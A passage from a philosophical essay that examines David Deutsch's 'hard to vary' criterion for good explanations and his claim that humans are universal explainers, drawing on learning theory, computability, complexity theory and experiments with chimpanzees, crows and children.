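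The guarantee holds only if the new cases come independently from the same population as the examples. With Greek weather records as the examples, it would not extend to Australia, where the tilt theory is most impressive. Popper counts a wider domain in a theory's favour, because more observations could refute the theory. But widening the domain can only raise the VC dimension or leave it unchanged, and a higher VC dimension weakens the guarantee.

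Corfield and his co-authors suggest that Popper was interested in scientists who look for examples that could refute a theory, whereas statisticians accept whatever examples arrive. Suppose a woman measures 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm, and a man 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm. To test the claim that a flat surface separates the sexes, Popper's scientist looks for a woman of 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm. Finding her would refute the claim, because the three sets of measurements lie on a straight line with the man's in the middle. Seldin and Schölkopf (2013), in *On the relations and differences between Popper dimension, exclusion dimension and VC-dimension*, also suggest this explanation. They find that Popper's measure is more closely related to measures in the theory of learning by queries, in which the learner chooses which cases to ask about.

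Neither dimension can replace Deutsch's standard. The VC dimension is a property of a set of hypotheses, and any single hypothesis, such as the tilt theory or one fixed version of the myth, has a VC dimension of zero. To compare them by VC dimension, someone would first have to decide which variants of the myth belong in the set. Counting adjustable numbers does not work either, because sine waves that differ only in frequency have one adjustable number but an infinite VC dimension: they can fit every labelling of arbitrarily many suitably placed points.

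### Simplicity and description length

Deutsch distinguishes his standard, that a good explanation is hard to vary, from Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation. He points out that "Demeter did it" is very simple and very easy to vary. The LessWrong post *David Deutsch: A new way to explain explanation* calls the two standards functionally the same, because a theory with fewer parameters is harder to vary.

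His reply works against a plain preference for short theories, but it is much weaker against the principle of minimum description length, the usual formal version of the razor. Its users choose the theory with the smallest total of

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the theory H, and L(D | H) is the number needed to write down the data D with the theory's help. (Solomonoff's weighting of hypotheses by program length expresses a similar preference.) "Demeter did it" takes very few bits to write, but it does not shorten the record of the weather at all. The magic seed adds to the length of the theory and saves nothing elsewhere, so description length counts against idle details much as Deutsch does.

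The two standards can give different results when a formula predicts well without explaining anything. Suppose someone fits a wave to temperatures through the year and turns it upside down south of the equator. This takes less space to write than the geometry of the Earth's orbit and the physics of heat, so the wave could be the better account by description length if the seasons are the only data. Deutsch would reject it because it doesn't explain what causes winter or what would happen on a planet with a different tilt. A defender of description length can answer that the geometry and the physics make the overall description shorter once the data include eclipses, ovens and everything else they help to describe. This is a good answer and it narrows the gap between the standards considerably, but it does not show that the shortest description of everything would be an explanation.

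### What a likelihood ratio leaves out

Bayesians also penalize flexible theories. Take five yes-or-no questions: whether the seasons are reversed in the south, whether the midsummer Sun stays up all night near the poles, whether places on the equator lack a cold season, whether the noon Sun is higher in summer, and whether summer days are longer. A storyteller could adapt the myth to fit any of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations of answers. Someone with no reason to prefer any of these variants would give each a probability of 1/32. The tilt theory, together with basic physics, entails the correct answer to all five questions.

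P(facts | myth) = (1/2)⁵ = 1/32

P(facts | tilt) = 1

likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ (1/32) = 32

A Bayesian multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio. Someone who first thought the myth ten times as probable as the tilt theory would now think the tilt theory 3.2 times as probable as the myth.

This captures Deutsch's complaint that the myth could have fitted anything. One of the 32 variants fits all five facts perfectly, but its prior probability (its probability before the evidence) was only 1/32 of the myth's. If a storyteller presented that variant as a separate theory after learning the facts, its likelihood would be 1 and the ratio would disappear. The Bayesian would then have to remember the other 31 variants and give this one a low prior.

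The ratio of 32 also does not show whether each part of the tilt theory helps explain the facts. If we add that a sun god approves of the tilt, the larger theory still entails all five facts, so its ratio against the myth is also 32. A Bayesian can answer that the addition lowers the prior, since two claims together are never more probable than either alone.

But a bare list of the five facts also has a ratio of 32 against the myth, even though it explains nothing. The tilt theory, with its physics, entails the list, so the list must be at least as probable as the theory. Popper concluded from cases like this that scientists are not looking for the most probable statements. A Bayesian can reasonably say that the list is not a rival to the theory, and that scientists should compare probabilities only among explanations. The Bayesian would then need some other way to tell which statements are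 explanations.

### Attempts to measure it

Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, tried to make the standard measurable in machines. He wanted to know why scientific theories work in new conditions while the learning systems of the time often failed. One system that played the video game Breakout better than people failed when researchers moved the paddle 3 per cent higher. A model trained on explosives and propellants predicted that a sugar molecule would have a high explosive energy.

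Internal variability, one of two quantities Elton distinguishes, is how far someone can alter a model without changing its predictions. He proposes to measure it by the size of the "Rashomon set", the set of models that fit the data equally well. For example, neural networks that start from different random values can reach the same accuracy while relying on different features of the data.

External variability is how far someone has to alter a model before it fits new data. If m is the model and s is the shortest program that reproduces the new data, Elton's measure is

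H(s | m)

which is the length of the shortest program that produces s when given m. Lower values are better for both quantities.

Elton acknowledges most of the gaps. Somebody has to decide what counts as a variant, because enough additions and deletions can turn any explanation into any other. The size of a Rashomon set is hard to find, and no program can compute H in general, though he suggests settling for approximations. The result also depends on the choice of old and new data, which Elton limits to data from physical phenomena, but this still leaves an enormous range.

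A more basic difficulty is that he deliberately treats explanations and predictive models alike, as functions that turn observations into predictions, which leaves out what Deutsch wants to judge. The measure of external variability can also reverse Deutsch's verdict. If one extra sentence can send Demeter's warmth to Australia, the myth needs little alteration and scores well, but Deutsch considers this ease of repair its main fault. The measure comes closer to measuring reach, since a theory that already covers the new data needs no alteration.

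Elton suggests that the brain learns in two ways. It fits flexible networks of neurons to sensory data, which probably accounts for most perception and movement, and it also conjectures hard-to-vary explanations and discards them when they fail. He roughly estimates that the senses would take 133 years to deliver enough information to set every connection in the brain, though he gives this figure little weight. He reports no experiment that separates the two processes, so the proposal remains a hypothesis.

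*Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (Habaraduwa, 2024) uses Deutsch's standard to criticise machine learning and attributes the reach of scientific explanations to their precision. A precise conjecture is hard to change to fit conflicting evidence. But precision cannot be enough, because a prophet could predict the exact minute the Sun will go out without explaining why. The paper does not propose a way to measure how hard an explanation is to vary, and there still seems to be no program that can score it.

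### Whether criticism needs a score

A blog post, *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch’s Framework and Brett Hall’s Defense*, argues that the lack of a measure is fatal. Without a procedure for deciding whether a detail matters, it argues, "hard to vary" means only that the person judging the explanation cannot imagine a change to it.

The objection is partly right, but it overstates how subjective the standard is. A critic can show that an explanation is easy to vary by producing a variant that works equally well, as Deutsch did with Persephone's escape, and anyone can check the variant. Nobody can prove that no such variant exists, so the judgment that an explanation is hard to vary is always provisional. Followers of Popper already regard every theory that has survived its tests as provisional.

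Deutsch says in the paper on testing that he does not need precise criteria. He calls an explanation bad to the extent that it seems not to account for the facts, seems to conflict with other good explanations, or could easily be adapted to account for anything. These faults do not add up to a total, and a theory may be better than another in one respect and worse in another, so some pairs of theories cannot be ranked. These criteria are still often enough for criticism. In 2011, physicists measured neutrinos, a type of subatomic particle, that seemed to travel faster than light. Nobody came up with a good explanation that involved new laws of physics, and the only good explanation turned out to be a badly attached optical cable, so the physicists could settle the matter without scoring the theory of relativity.

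The objection that how hard an explanation is to vary depends on background knowledge is harder to dismiss. To a modern reader, another god could easily take Demeter's place in the myth. An ancient Greek could have objected that she was already the goddess of the harvest, that other stories made her Persephone's mother, and that putting Poseidon in her place would contradict all of them. To that Greek, the myth was fairly hard to vary. Deutsch can answer that those other stories were just as easy to change, while the geometry behind the tilt theory is hard to change. This seems right, but it means people have to judge whole networks of beliefs, and two people who start from different networks may disagree for a long time.

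The blog post also calls the standard circular, because a critic has to know what it means to account for the facts before asking whether a variant still does so. The standard would be circular as a definition of explanation, but Deutsch defines explanation without it and uses hardness to vary only to compare explanations. But his critics are right that he largely leaves readers to judge what counts as "accounting for" the facts.

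People may also use the standard to dismiss whatever they dislike. In the 2009 talk, Deutsch says that anyone who forecasts that a trend will continue, without a hard-to-vary account of its cause, is in effect saying that a wizard did it. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that lung cancer patients were much more likely to be smokers. Nobody knew how smoke caused cancer, so a tobacco company could have used Deutsch's argument to dismiss the finding. The statistician Ronald Fisher later suggested that a gene might cause both the cancer and the wish to smoke.

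Deutsch's best reply, in his paper, is that anyone who dismisses a theory's flaws as unreal has to explain why, and others can criticise that explanation. In 1959, for example, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues criticised Fisher's gene explanation. They pointed out that if smokers had nine times the risk of lung cancer, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody had any independent reason to believe that, so "smoking causes cancer" was already the better explanation, even though its mechanism was unknown.

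Deutsch also treats his own methodology as a conjecture that people can criticise for how well it solves philosophical problems. So it is open to refutation, contrary to the blog post, though he does not say what would count decisively against it. The reply that criticism needs no score works for people, who can compare two explanations and argue about them. But a programmer would still have to write a procedure that finds variants of an explanation, identifies those that account for the same facts, and determines which differences matter.

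## The argument from universal computers to universal explainers

Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers starts from computational universality, the fact that one general-purpose computer can run any other computer's programs. In the 2019 essay, Deutsch applies this to minds in a few lines, which amount to the following argument:

1. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system.
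2. The human brain is a universal computer, apart from limits on its speed and memory.
3. People can use technology to extend both.
4. All thinking is computation.
5. Therefore no mind can think anything that people could not, in principle, think too.

The claim about simulation comes from physics, and the claim about adding speed and memory comes from physics and engineering. The claim about the brain rests partly on common experience, because anyone who can follow written instructions can carry out the steps of a program with pencil and paper. The claim that all thinking is computation is a conjecture about minds, and it follows from the claim about simulation only if a mind is nothing more than what a physical brain does. The conclusion is also about minds, and a reader can accept all four premises and still reject it.

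### The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle

In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed a limit on what anyone could compute. Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. He conjectured that one universal version of it could compute everything that people would naturally call computable. He was not happy with his reasons for this, and Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* quotes his remark that all such arguments are "bound to be, fundamentally, appeals to intuition".

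In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) replaced the intuitive notion of "computable" with a physical one, whatever a real physical system could compute. According to his principle, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system by finite means. A computer works by finite means if each step follows a finite rule and depends on and changes only a finite part of the machine. Its simulation is perfect if every possible experimental result has the same probability in the simulation as in the original system, so that no experiment could distinguish the two.

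Turing's machine cannot do this for classical physics. A classical particle can be at any point along a continuous line, and there are more such points than finite inputs for the machine, so the machine can only approximate. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer. He argued that it could simulate any real finite system perfectly, and an ideal, completely isolated one to any desired accuracy. It computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers as Turing's machine.

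Deutsch did not present the principle as a truth of logic. He pointed out that a physical device might conceivably determine, within a fixed time, whether any given program would ever stop running, which no Turing machine can do for every program. No single experiment could refute the principle, because if one program fails to simulate a system, there are infinitely many others to try. But a well-tested theory that contradicted the principle would refute it indirectly. According to Deutsch, the conservation of energy has the same status.

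In 1985 Deutsch said only that the principle was consistent with the interactions physicists knew of in nature. By 2012 he wrote that universality had been only a guess before he "proved it" in the 1980s with his quantum version of the theory, as quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. The earlier wording is safer because the general rules of quantum theory do not by themselves exclude processes that no computer could reproduce, so a proof needs further assumptions about nature. Roger Penrose, who communicated the 1985 paper to the Royal Society, later argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that mathematical insight depends on physics that no computer can simulate. Nobody has found such a process in the brain or anywhere else, so the principle is still the best-supported premise of the argument.

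*Why no AGI?* raises a different objection, that even a simulation accurate down to the last atom provides no definition of a vehicle or a game, because almost anything can be a vehicle and no arrangement of atoms is common to all games. That's true, but a simulated brain would not need the definition, because it would recognise vehicles in whatever way the original brain did. The objection works better against a programmer who hopes to find out what a game is by inspecting the atoms.

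In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Walker brought Deutsch together with the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubted that a simulated mind would feel anything. Deutsch raised the thought experiment of replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with silicon chips. If the person noticed a difference even though the chips did the same processing, the mind would have to involve something besides computation. Pinker answered that an observer would notice nothing, but that the person's experience might fade, as in falling asleep. This possibility matters much more for consciousness than for explanation, because a person whose chips sent the same signals would still write the same theories and find the same faults in them.

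Deutsch called himself a computer program, but not an algorithm. An algorithm in the strict sense is a procedure guaranteed to stop once it has computed what its designer intended, and Deutsch does not say that thinking is one. He told Pinker that if someone asked him to solve a physics problem, he might come back a year later and say that it was insoluble.

### From running a program to understanding

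Deutsch also told Pinker that the main thing a universal machine would lack is knowledge. People can program it to speak any language, but it does not come with that ability. The same goes for a brain. Its universal hardware supports this statement:

For every explanation, there is some program that a brain could run and that would create it.

Deutsch's theory needs a much stronger statement:

There is one program that could create every explanation, and people already have it.

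Every phenomenon could be explained by some program without any single program being able to explain them all. The four premises leave open whether the program in a human head can explain all of them or only a great many.

In the *David Deutsch* episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch divides his argument into hardware and software halves. He considers the suggestion that other beings have special hardware for concepts that people might be unable to grasp, or that people have special hardware for love that an AGI would lack. He answers that any such hardware can only be another computer. It would affect the rest of the brain through electrical signals and changes in chemical concentrations, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job.

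This is a good answer to someone who thinks that a missing piece of brain would put an idea out of reach forever, but it is another argument about hardware. If a person needed the device to have the idea, their mind could not have had it without the device. To show that no one would ever need such a device, Deutsch has to make an argument about the program that people are already running.

### The jump to universality

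In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues that when people or evolution improve a system for some limited purpose, a small change often makes it universal all at once, which he calls the jump to universality. In the nineteenth century, Charles Babbage designed a Difference Engine that could calculate only certain kinds of mathematical tables. He then planned an Analytical Engine that would take its instructions from punched cards. He never finished it, but it would have been a universal computer. Another of Deutsch's examples is the genetic code, which evolved when all organisms were single cells and later, almost unchanged, specified trees and people.

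Logic circuits show how small the change can be. A circuit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and one output can follow any of 16 rules, since each of the four combinations of inputs may give 0 or 1. An AND gate gives 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one of them is. With any number of these gates, an engineer can build circuits for only four of the 16 rules: AND, OR and the two that pass one input through unchanged. If the engineer can also use NOT gates, which swap 0 and 1, all 16 become possible. The same three kinds of gate are enough for every rule with a hundred inputs.

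Cost can also favour universality. Deutsch told Walker that engineers once built special circuits for washing machines, but now find it cheaper to program a universal chip. Pinker replied that such a chip would be a poor choice for playing video games. Deutsch agreed that inputs and outputs will always need special hardware, but said this does not affect the underlying computation.

Deutsch conjectures that human minds made a jump of this kind. People can explain why stars shine, although the answer was of no use to their ancestors, and a collection of separate tricks for finding food and mates would be unlikely to give them that ability. This is some evidence that human thought is very general. But nobody can prove that minds are universal in the way mathematicians prove that AND, OR and NOT are enough, because that proof relies on an exact description of every possible circuit, and nobody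 has such a description of every possible explanation or a list of the basic operations of explaining. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch calls it his guess that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer. He allows that there might be other levels of universality, and only "tentatively" assumes that there are not.

His 2019 essay adds an argument from Popper. If all explanatory knowledge comes from conjecture and criticism, then every thinking being has to create it in fundamentally the same way, and no alien or machine could have a superior method. But two minds could share a method and still differ in the conjectures they are able to make. Evolution has used variation and selection for billions of years without producing a large animal that rolls on wheels, perhaps because half a wheel is useless. Deutsch's reply,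 in *The Beginning of Infinity*, is that every ancestor of an organism had to survive, but the ideas that lead a thinker to a good theory need not work at all. That removes one obstacle to reaching ideas far from those a mind already has, though there may be others.

### Finite memory

One participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal. A brain's memory is finite, so the participant concluded that "there's no jump to universality because there is no jump to infinity."

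This takes the definition too literally. Deutsch's 1985 model has an infinite memory, but any computation uses only a finite part of it. A real computer needs more memory whenever it runs out. Deutsch pointed out to Walker that the computer he was speaking on had a limited memory and would eventually break down, and that neither fact affected their conversation. People have used writing to extend their memories for thousands of years. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was.

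People can keep only a few things in mind at once, and writing things down does not change that. This limit hardly matters for computation. In 1962, Marvin Minsky described a universal Turing machine with only seven internal states and four symbols, which stores everything else on its tape. Understanding may demand more, since a student can check every line of a long proof and still not see why the theorem is true. Mathematicians deal with this by grouping many steps into a single idea and naming it, and they have got remarkably far this way. Their success is a reason to expect that people can break up most explanations into manageable parts, but it does not prove that they can always do so.

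Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, raised a larger worry that people may only ever be able to reach a finite amount of matter, and so only a finite amount of computation. Deutsch replied that theories of cosmology change about once a decade, and that he would not alter his view even if this one turned out to be right. The limit would then come from the universe rather than from a defect in human brains, and people could still choose what to do with the memory they had. This reply protects the claim that people are no worse off than other minds, but "any explanation" then has to become "any explanation that fits in the available universe".

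Deutsch also told Patel that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubted that people could extend their brains so freely. Adding processing inside the skull is harder than adding paper, so Deutsch is making a forecast about technology. Until people can speed up their thinking this way, a machine could be far ahead of them.

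### Following the steps without understanding them

Another participant in the discussion said they could probably compute A(5, 5), given an endless notebook and endless time. A(5, 5) is a value of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that even A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. But the participant would not understand the result, in the sense of being able to fit it into a picture of the world or tell a story about it.

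John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his Chinese room, a thought experiment meant to show that running a program is not enough for understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook to answer questions written in Chinese. A Chinese speaker would accept his answers, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. The usual reply is that the man is only one component, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese.

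If that reply is correct, it saves the claim that thinking is computation, but it does not help Deutsch show that people can understand everything. Suppose the rulebook describes the mind of an alien physicist, and someone working through it by hand writes out a theory that no person has managed to follow. On that reply, the emulated alien understands the theory, but the person following the rulebook still doesn't, even though their brain has run the right program, or at least directed it. Deutsch's argument requires that people understand the theory themselves.

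He could say that the person should connect the alien program to their own mind instead of running it on paper. The artificial device for love would work this way, exchanging signals with the rest of the brain as natural parts do. One participant in the LessWrong discussion accepted that such slow additions would let their future self understand anything. But that future self might be unable to come back and explain it to their present self, just as the participant could not explain to their kindergarten self what group theory, a branch of algebra, implies for semiconductors.

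The kindergarten example supports Deutsch's argument. The child did come to understand such things by learning one idea after another, without new parts in the brain. So a mind can, after some years of learning, understand an idea that was once completely out of its reach. Nobody knows whether ordinary learning leads to every idea. If some ideas require new components, then people as they are now are not universal explainers, even if they can turn themselves into universal explainers.

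### Inborn limits on concepts

The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people may be able to solve, from mysteries, which lie outside the range of the human mind. His example is a maze in which a rat has to turn right at every junction with a prime number. A rat can learn many mazes, but it never learns this one, because it cannot form the concept of a prime number. Chomsky sees no reason why evolution should have exempted people from similar limits.

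The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the idea its best-known form in a 1989 paper, *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* He calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. McGinn thinks that a natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and that people are closed to the theory that describes this property. People know their own consciousness by introspection, which reveals nothing about neurons. They study neurons with their senses, but however closely they look, they never perceive consciousness there. He argues that they can't infer the property either, because an inference from what people perceive introduces only concepts of the same general kind as what they perceived.

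The weak step in McGinn's argument is the one about inference. Nobody perceives curved spacetime or a quantum field, and physicists guessed these concepts rather than reaching them by extending what they saw. Anyone who shares Deutsch's view that theories are conjectures has good reason to reject that step. In a different reply, to comparisons with animals, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that electrons do not baffle a monkey because it cannot understand the questions about them, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. That difference is real, but people might still understand a question without being able to understand its answer.

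In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch replies to Rees that if the limit is speed or memory, computers can remove it. If no amount of automation could remove it, Deutsch argues, then Rees is saying that part of the world is inexplicable. Deutsch considers this an appeal to the supernatural, no better than the myth of Persephone, since someone could say the same about anything. In the podcast, he adds that people who believe something is impossible should explain why, as logicians did when they proved that some mathematical questions are undecidable.

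Rees has a third option. A part of the world could have a good explanation that people's present program cannot create but a differently organised program could. This would involve nothing supernatural, just as quantum theory is explicable even though chimpanzees can't explain it. Deutsch would say that chimpanzees create no explanations at all, while people have made the jump to universality. He may well be right, but then the answer to Rees depends on that jump and gives it no independent support.

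Deutsch's demand for an explanation is still reasonable. Chomsky's point that evolved organs have limits doesn't show where the limits of thought lie, and earlier thinkers could have used it against chemistry or genetics. The philosopher Auguste Comte declared in 1835 that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars, but within about 25 years Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen had shown how to determine it from their light. Such cases are evidence against claims that a particular question is beyond human understanding, but they do little to refute the claim that some questions are, because people would never notice an idea they could not form.

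### Searches that take too long

Deutsch says in the 2019 essay that a person's quest for understanding is, in the broadest sense, a search through a space of ideas far too large to search exhaustively. Computational complexity theory is the study of how the time and memory a problem requires grow with its size. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, argued in a 2011 essay, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, that philosophers lose a great deal by asking only what is computable and not how much time and memory it takes to compute.

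Suppose that the theories that might solve some problem differ in 100 yes-or-no details, and that a theory with 99 details right looks no better than one with none. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A computer that checks 10¹⁸ of them a second needs up to

2¹⁰⁰ ÷ 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.27 × 10¹² seconds ≈ 40,000 years

Each additional detail doubles the search time. With 120 details, the search takes about 42 billion years, three times the age of the universe. A computer twice as fast can handle only one more detail in the same time.

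Quantum computers help less than people often suppose. Y Combinator's *Scott Aaronson on Computational Complexity Theory and Quantum Computers* (2018) opens with why they do not solve hard search problems outright. For a search with no clues, Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm reduces the number of steps to roughly its square root. A quantum computer that took 10¹⁸ steps a second, far beyond any that exists, would get through the 100 details in about a millisecond. With 200 details, it would again need 40,000 years. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better on this kind of search.

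Deutsch accepts such limits. He tells Patel that nobody could solve certain travelling-salesman problems, which ask for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, within the age of the universe. But he insists on separating limits of time and memory from limits on what a computer can compute, because computational universality only makes sense with that distinction. He is right as a matter of definition, but anyone who wants to know what people will ever find out has to consider both kinds of limit.

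His best reply is that a new idea can make a hopeless search easy. With 30 cities there are 29!/2 possible round trips, about 4.4 × 10³⁰, and checking them all at 10¹⁸ a second would take 140,000 years. In 1962, three mathematicians, Richard Bellman and the pair Michael Held and Richard Karp, published a method that stores the best routes through smaller groups of cities and reuses them. It needs roughly

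30² × 2³⁰ ≈ 10¹² steps

which the same computer could finish in about a microsecond. Results about complexity also usually concern the worst cases and exact answers. In practice, mathematicians have found the shortest tour for one problem with 85,900 points, and good approximate answers are much easier to get. Good scientists seldom face a search with no clues, because criticism of a failed theory tells them something about where to look next.

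This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a large space of ideas makes discovery hopeless. But the better method still takes twice as long, or slightly more, for every added city, so it too becomes impractical once there are enough cities. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved it, that no method can solve every travelling-salesman problem quickly, so the ability to have new ideas does not guarantee that a shortcut exists.

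Deutsch also replies that people can understand something they cannot compute. He imagines that the laws of physics contain an undecidable function f. Physicists could not calculate f(x), which would make their predictions worse, but they could still write the function into their theories and understand its properties. This seems correct, and it is consistent with the case of the participant who could compute A(5, 5) without understanding it. But if understanding and computing are each possible without the other, the universality of computation is weaker evidence for a universality of understanding. Physicists would also find it hard to choose between two theories if every prediction on which they differed took 40,000 years to work out.

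Deutsch seems to have once taken resource limits more seriously. In *The Fabric of Reality*, he uses "universality" for computers that can do their work without impracticably large resources. In a straightforward simulation of 100 interacting particles with two states each, an ordinary computer must track 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, which a quantum computer avoids. By that stricter standard, a person with a pencil is probably not universal, though a person with a quantum computer might be.

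Aaronson's essay gives the example of finding the next prime number after the largest one known. The simple procedure of testing each larger number in turn is certain to succeed, yet nobody would say that people already know this prime. Similarly, it may be true that people could create a certain explanation given enough time, and also that nobody ever will.

### Whether machines could surpass people in kind

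Limits from complexity apply to machines as well as people. If no shortcut exists, an AGI has to make the same long search, so these limits give no reason to think that machines could understand things that people in principle cannot. They weaken Deutsch's optimism about what any mind will find out, but they don't undermine his comparison between minds.

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch writes that "there can be no such thing as a superhuman mind as such". In his view, automation could only make the existing kind of thinking faster and give it more memory. An objection on the mathematician Olle Häggström's blog (Haggstrom 2022) is that a difference in military power would be one important sense in which people and AIs were not equals. Deutsch could grant this without giving up his claim, which is about what minds can understand, not who would win a conflict. But his argument does not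 show that machines could not overpower people, since a machine that thought a million times faster than people would get through 40,000 years of human thought in about two weeks.

Deutsch says in the 2019 essay that technology can equalise speed and memory, so better hardware gives machines no unique advantage. He would be right if people could speed up their own thinking to match. If they could only consult the faster machine, they would get its results before they understood them, and might need generations to catch up. A Fourmilab review of the book goes further, listing "our own intellectually transcendent descendents" among the tools that people might build to explain everything. Including them makes the claim that people can explain everything almost impossible to deny, because it would hold even if only the descendants understood anything.

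Some people reject the idea of a superhuman mind without relying on universality. In an exchange that Aaronson published on his blog, Pinker says that anyone can define "superintelligence", just as anyone can define "miracle" or "perpetual motion machine". He would rather study what particular algorithms can and cannot do. But on his view people have no universal ability either, which leaves open the possibility that machines could understand things people can't.

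The argument still supports a conditional claim. If people already have a program that can reach every explanation, then a machine can surpass them only in speed, memory and what it happens to know. That people have such a program remains a conjecture, and Deutsch and his critics disagree about how anyone could test it. When Patel asked what would falsify the related theory that all interesting problems are soluble, Deutsch called it a philosophical theory that no experiment could prove wrong. *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch’s Framework and Brett Hall’s Defense* objects to shielding a theory from experiment in this way, because the theory of universal explainers makes a prediction about physical systems, that nothing except a person will ever create explanations without limit. This prediction is a poor example, because Deutsch counts anything that creates explanations as a person,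 so no machine could refute it.

A better test would be a machine that produced a theory which passed every experiment and withstood every criticism, while nobody could understand why it worked, even after years of teaching with the help of every available computer. A defender could always say that people needed more time, but that reply would be much less convincing after a hundred years than after one.

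## Whether the ability to explain comes in degrees

Deutsch holds that a system either is a universal explainer or creates no explanations. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes him as claiming that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers". In his view, people are universal explainers unless they have severe brain damage, and no other known animal is one.

Universality cannot come in degrees, since a system that can create every explanation but one is not universal. But a system might create a few explanations without being universal, much as Babbage's Difference Engine would have calculated some tables but could not have run every program. Deutsch has to assume that no such limited explainers exist. If they do, animals and very young children are the obvious candidates.

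The assumption matters for his inference that a single idea may separate present programs from AGI, which he bases on the small difference between human and chimpanzee DNA. Geneticists count about 35 million single-letter differences, roughly half of which arose in the human line. At two bits a letter, the human half comes to about 4 megabytes. Most of the changes probably do nothing, but even 1 per cent of them would come to some 40 kilobytes, or about 15 pages of print. That is enough for one major idea or a dozen lesser ones. A few changes might also just make the brain grow for longer, and a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. In that case human intelligence could be a larger amount of something apes already have.

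Deutsch doubts that size matters so much. In the *David Deutsch* episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he says that apes have far less memory than people, but that people never use all of theirs at once. He guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human mind, though he thinks it would be highly immoral to put a person in such deficient hardware. Nobody knows how to make these changes, so the guess is untested.

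### A block that will not stand

In *Do chimpanzees seek explanations?*, Povinelli and Dunphy-Lelii (2001) tested whether chimpanzees and young children look for a cause when a familiar task suddenly stops working. *Do Nonhumans Seek Explanations?* (Völter, Lambert and Huber, 2020) describes the main experiment. The chimpanzees spent six months learning to stand a block upright on a platform. Eighteen five-year-old children learned the same task from a short demonstration, spoken instructions and two practice trials. The experimenter then secretly swapped the block for one that looked identical but would not stay up. The chimpanzees did not examine the block, but 61 per cent of the children inspected the bottom of it at least once. Two children asked "Why?" and two others suggested a physical cause.

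This is what Deutsch would expect, but seven of the children did not look underneath either, and nobody concludes that those seven cannot explain things. Völter and colleagues point out that the chimpanzees had learned the task through months of rewards, so they may have blamed their own movements when it failed. In an earlier experiment, the same chimpanzees had explored other faulty blocks, which had slightly bevelled ends, about as much as the children did. Povinelli and Dunphy-Lelii attribute this to the visible difference in shape. Povinelli later lost faith in such tasks, and Povinelli and Henley (2020) argue that new variants will never support strong conclusions about higher-order causal reasoning in chimpanzees.

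### Chimpanzees that change their minds

More recent experiments tested how chimpanzees respond to evidence against a belief. *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) reports that chimpanzees kept their first belief about where food was when the evidence against it was weaker, and changed it when that evidence was stronger. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, describes four experiments. In the first two, with 15 chimpanzees, an experimenter hid food in one of two places and gave evidence for one place, then for the other. The chimpanzees switched significantly more often when the first piece of evidence was weaker (p < 0.001 in both).

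The third experiment, with 22 chimpanzees, comes closer to criticism. A chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass and chose that location. The experimenter then revealed a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it. This removed the reason for the first choice without giving the chimpanzee direct evidence for the other location. Chimpanzees switched locations significantly more often than when the screen turned out to be clear. They did the same after choosing a location because of a rattling sound and then learning that a stone could have made it.

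These results weaken any claim that only people can find fault with the grounds for a belief. But the experimenters supplied the two possibilities, and the chimpanzees only had to choose between left and right. Deutsch objects that Bayesian updating selects among guesses without creating any, and the same objection applies here. Chimpanzees may therefore have part of the ability to criticise explanations and little or none of the ability to conjecture them. If so, at least one component of explaining comes in degrees, though the ability as a whole may not.

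### Crows and hidden causes

Taylor, Cheke and colleagues (2014), in *Of babies and birds*, tested whether New Caledonian crows, which make tools in the wild, could invent an action from something they had only watched happen. A clear box held meat on a platform. Above it, on a ledge inside the box, was a block tied to another piece of meat. When crows pulled at this second piece, the block fell onto the platform, which turned and released the food. The experimenters then put the block on the ground outside the box. To get the meat, a crow had to pick up the block and drop it through the correct hole out of six.

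None of five crows did this in 100 trials each, while 16 of 22 two-year-olds solved the same problem to get a marble. Three other crows learned the action when the experimenters rewarded each small step, so crows could make the movements. An adult urged the children to "get the ball" but never told them how. *Corvids create novel causal interventions after all* calls the conclusion about crows premature because of problems with the method and the theory.

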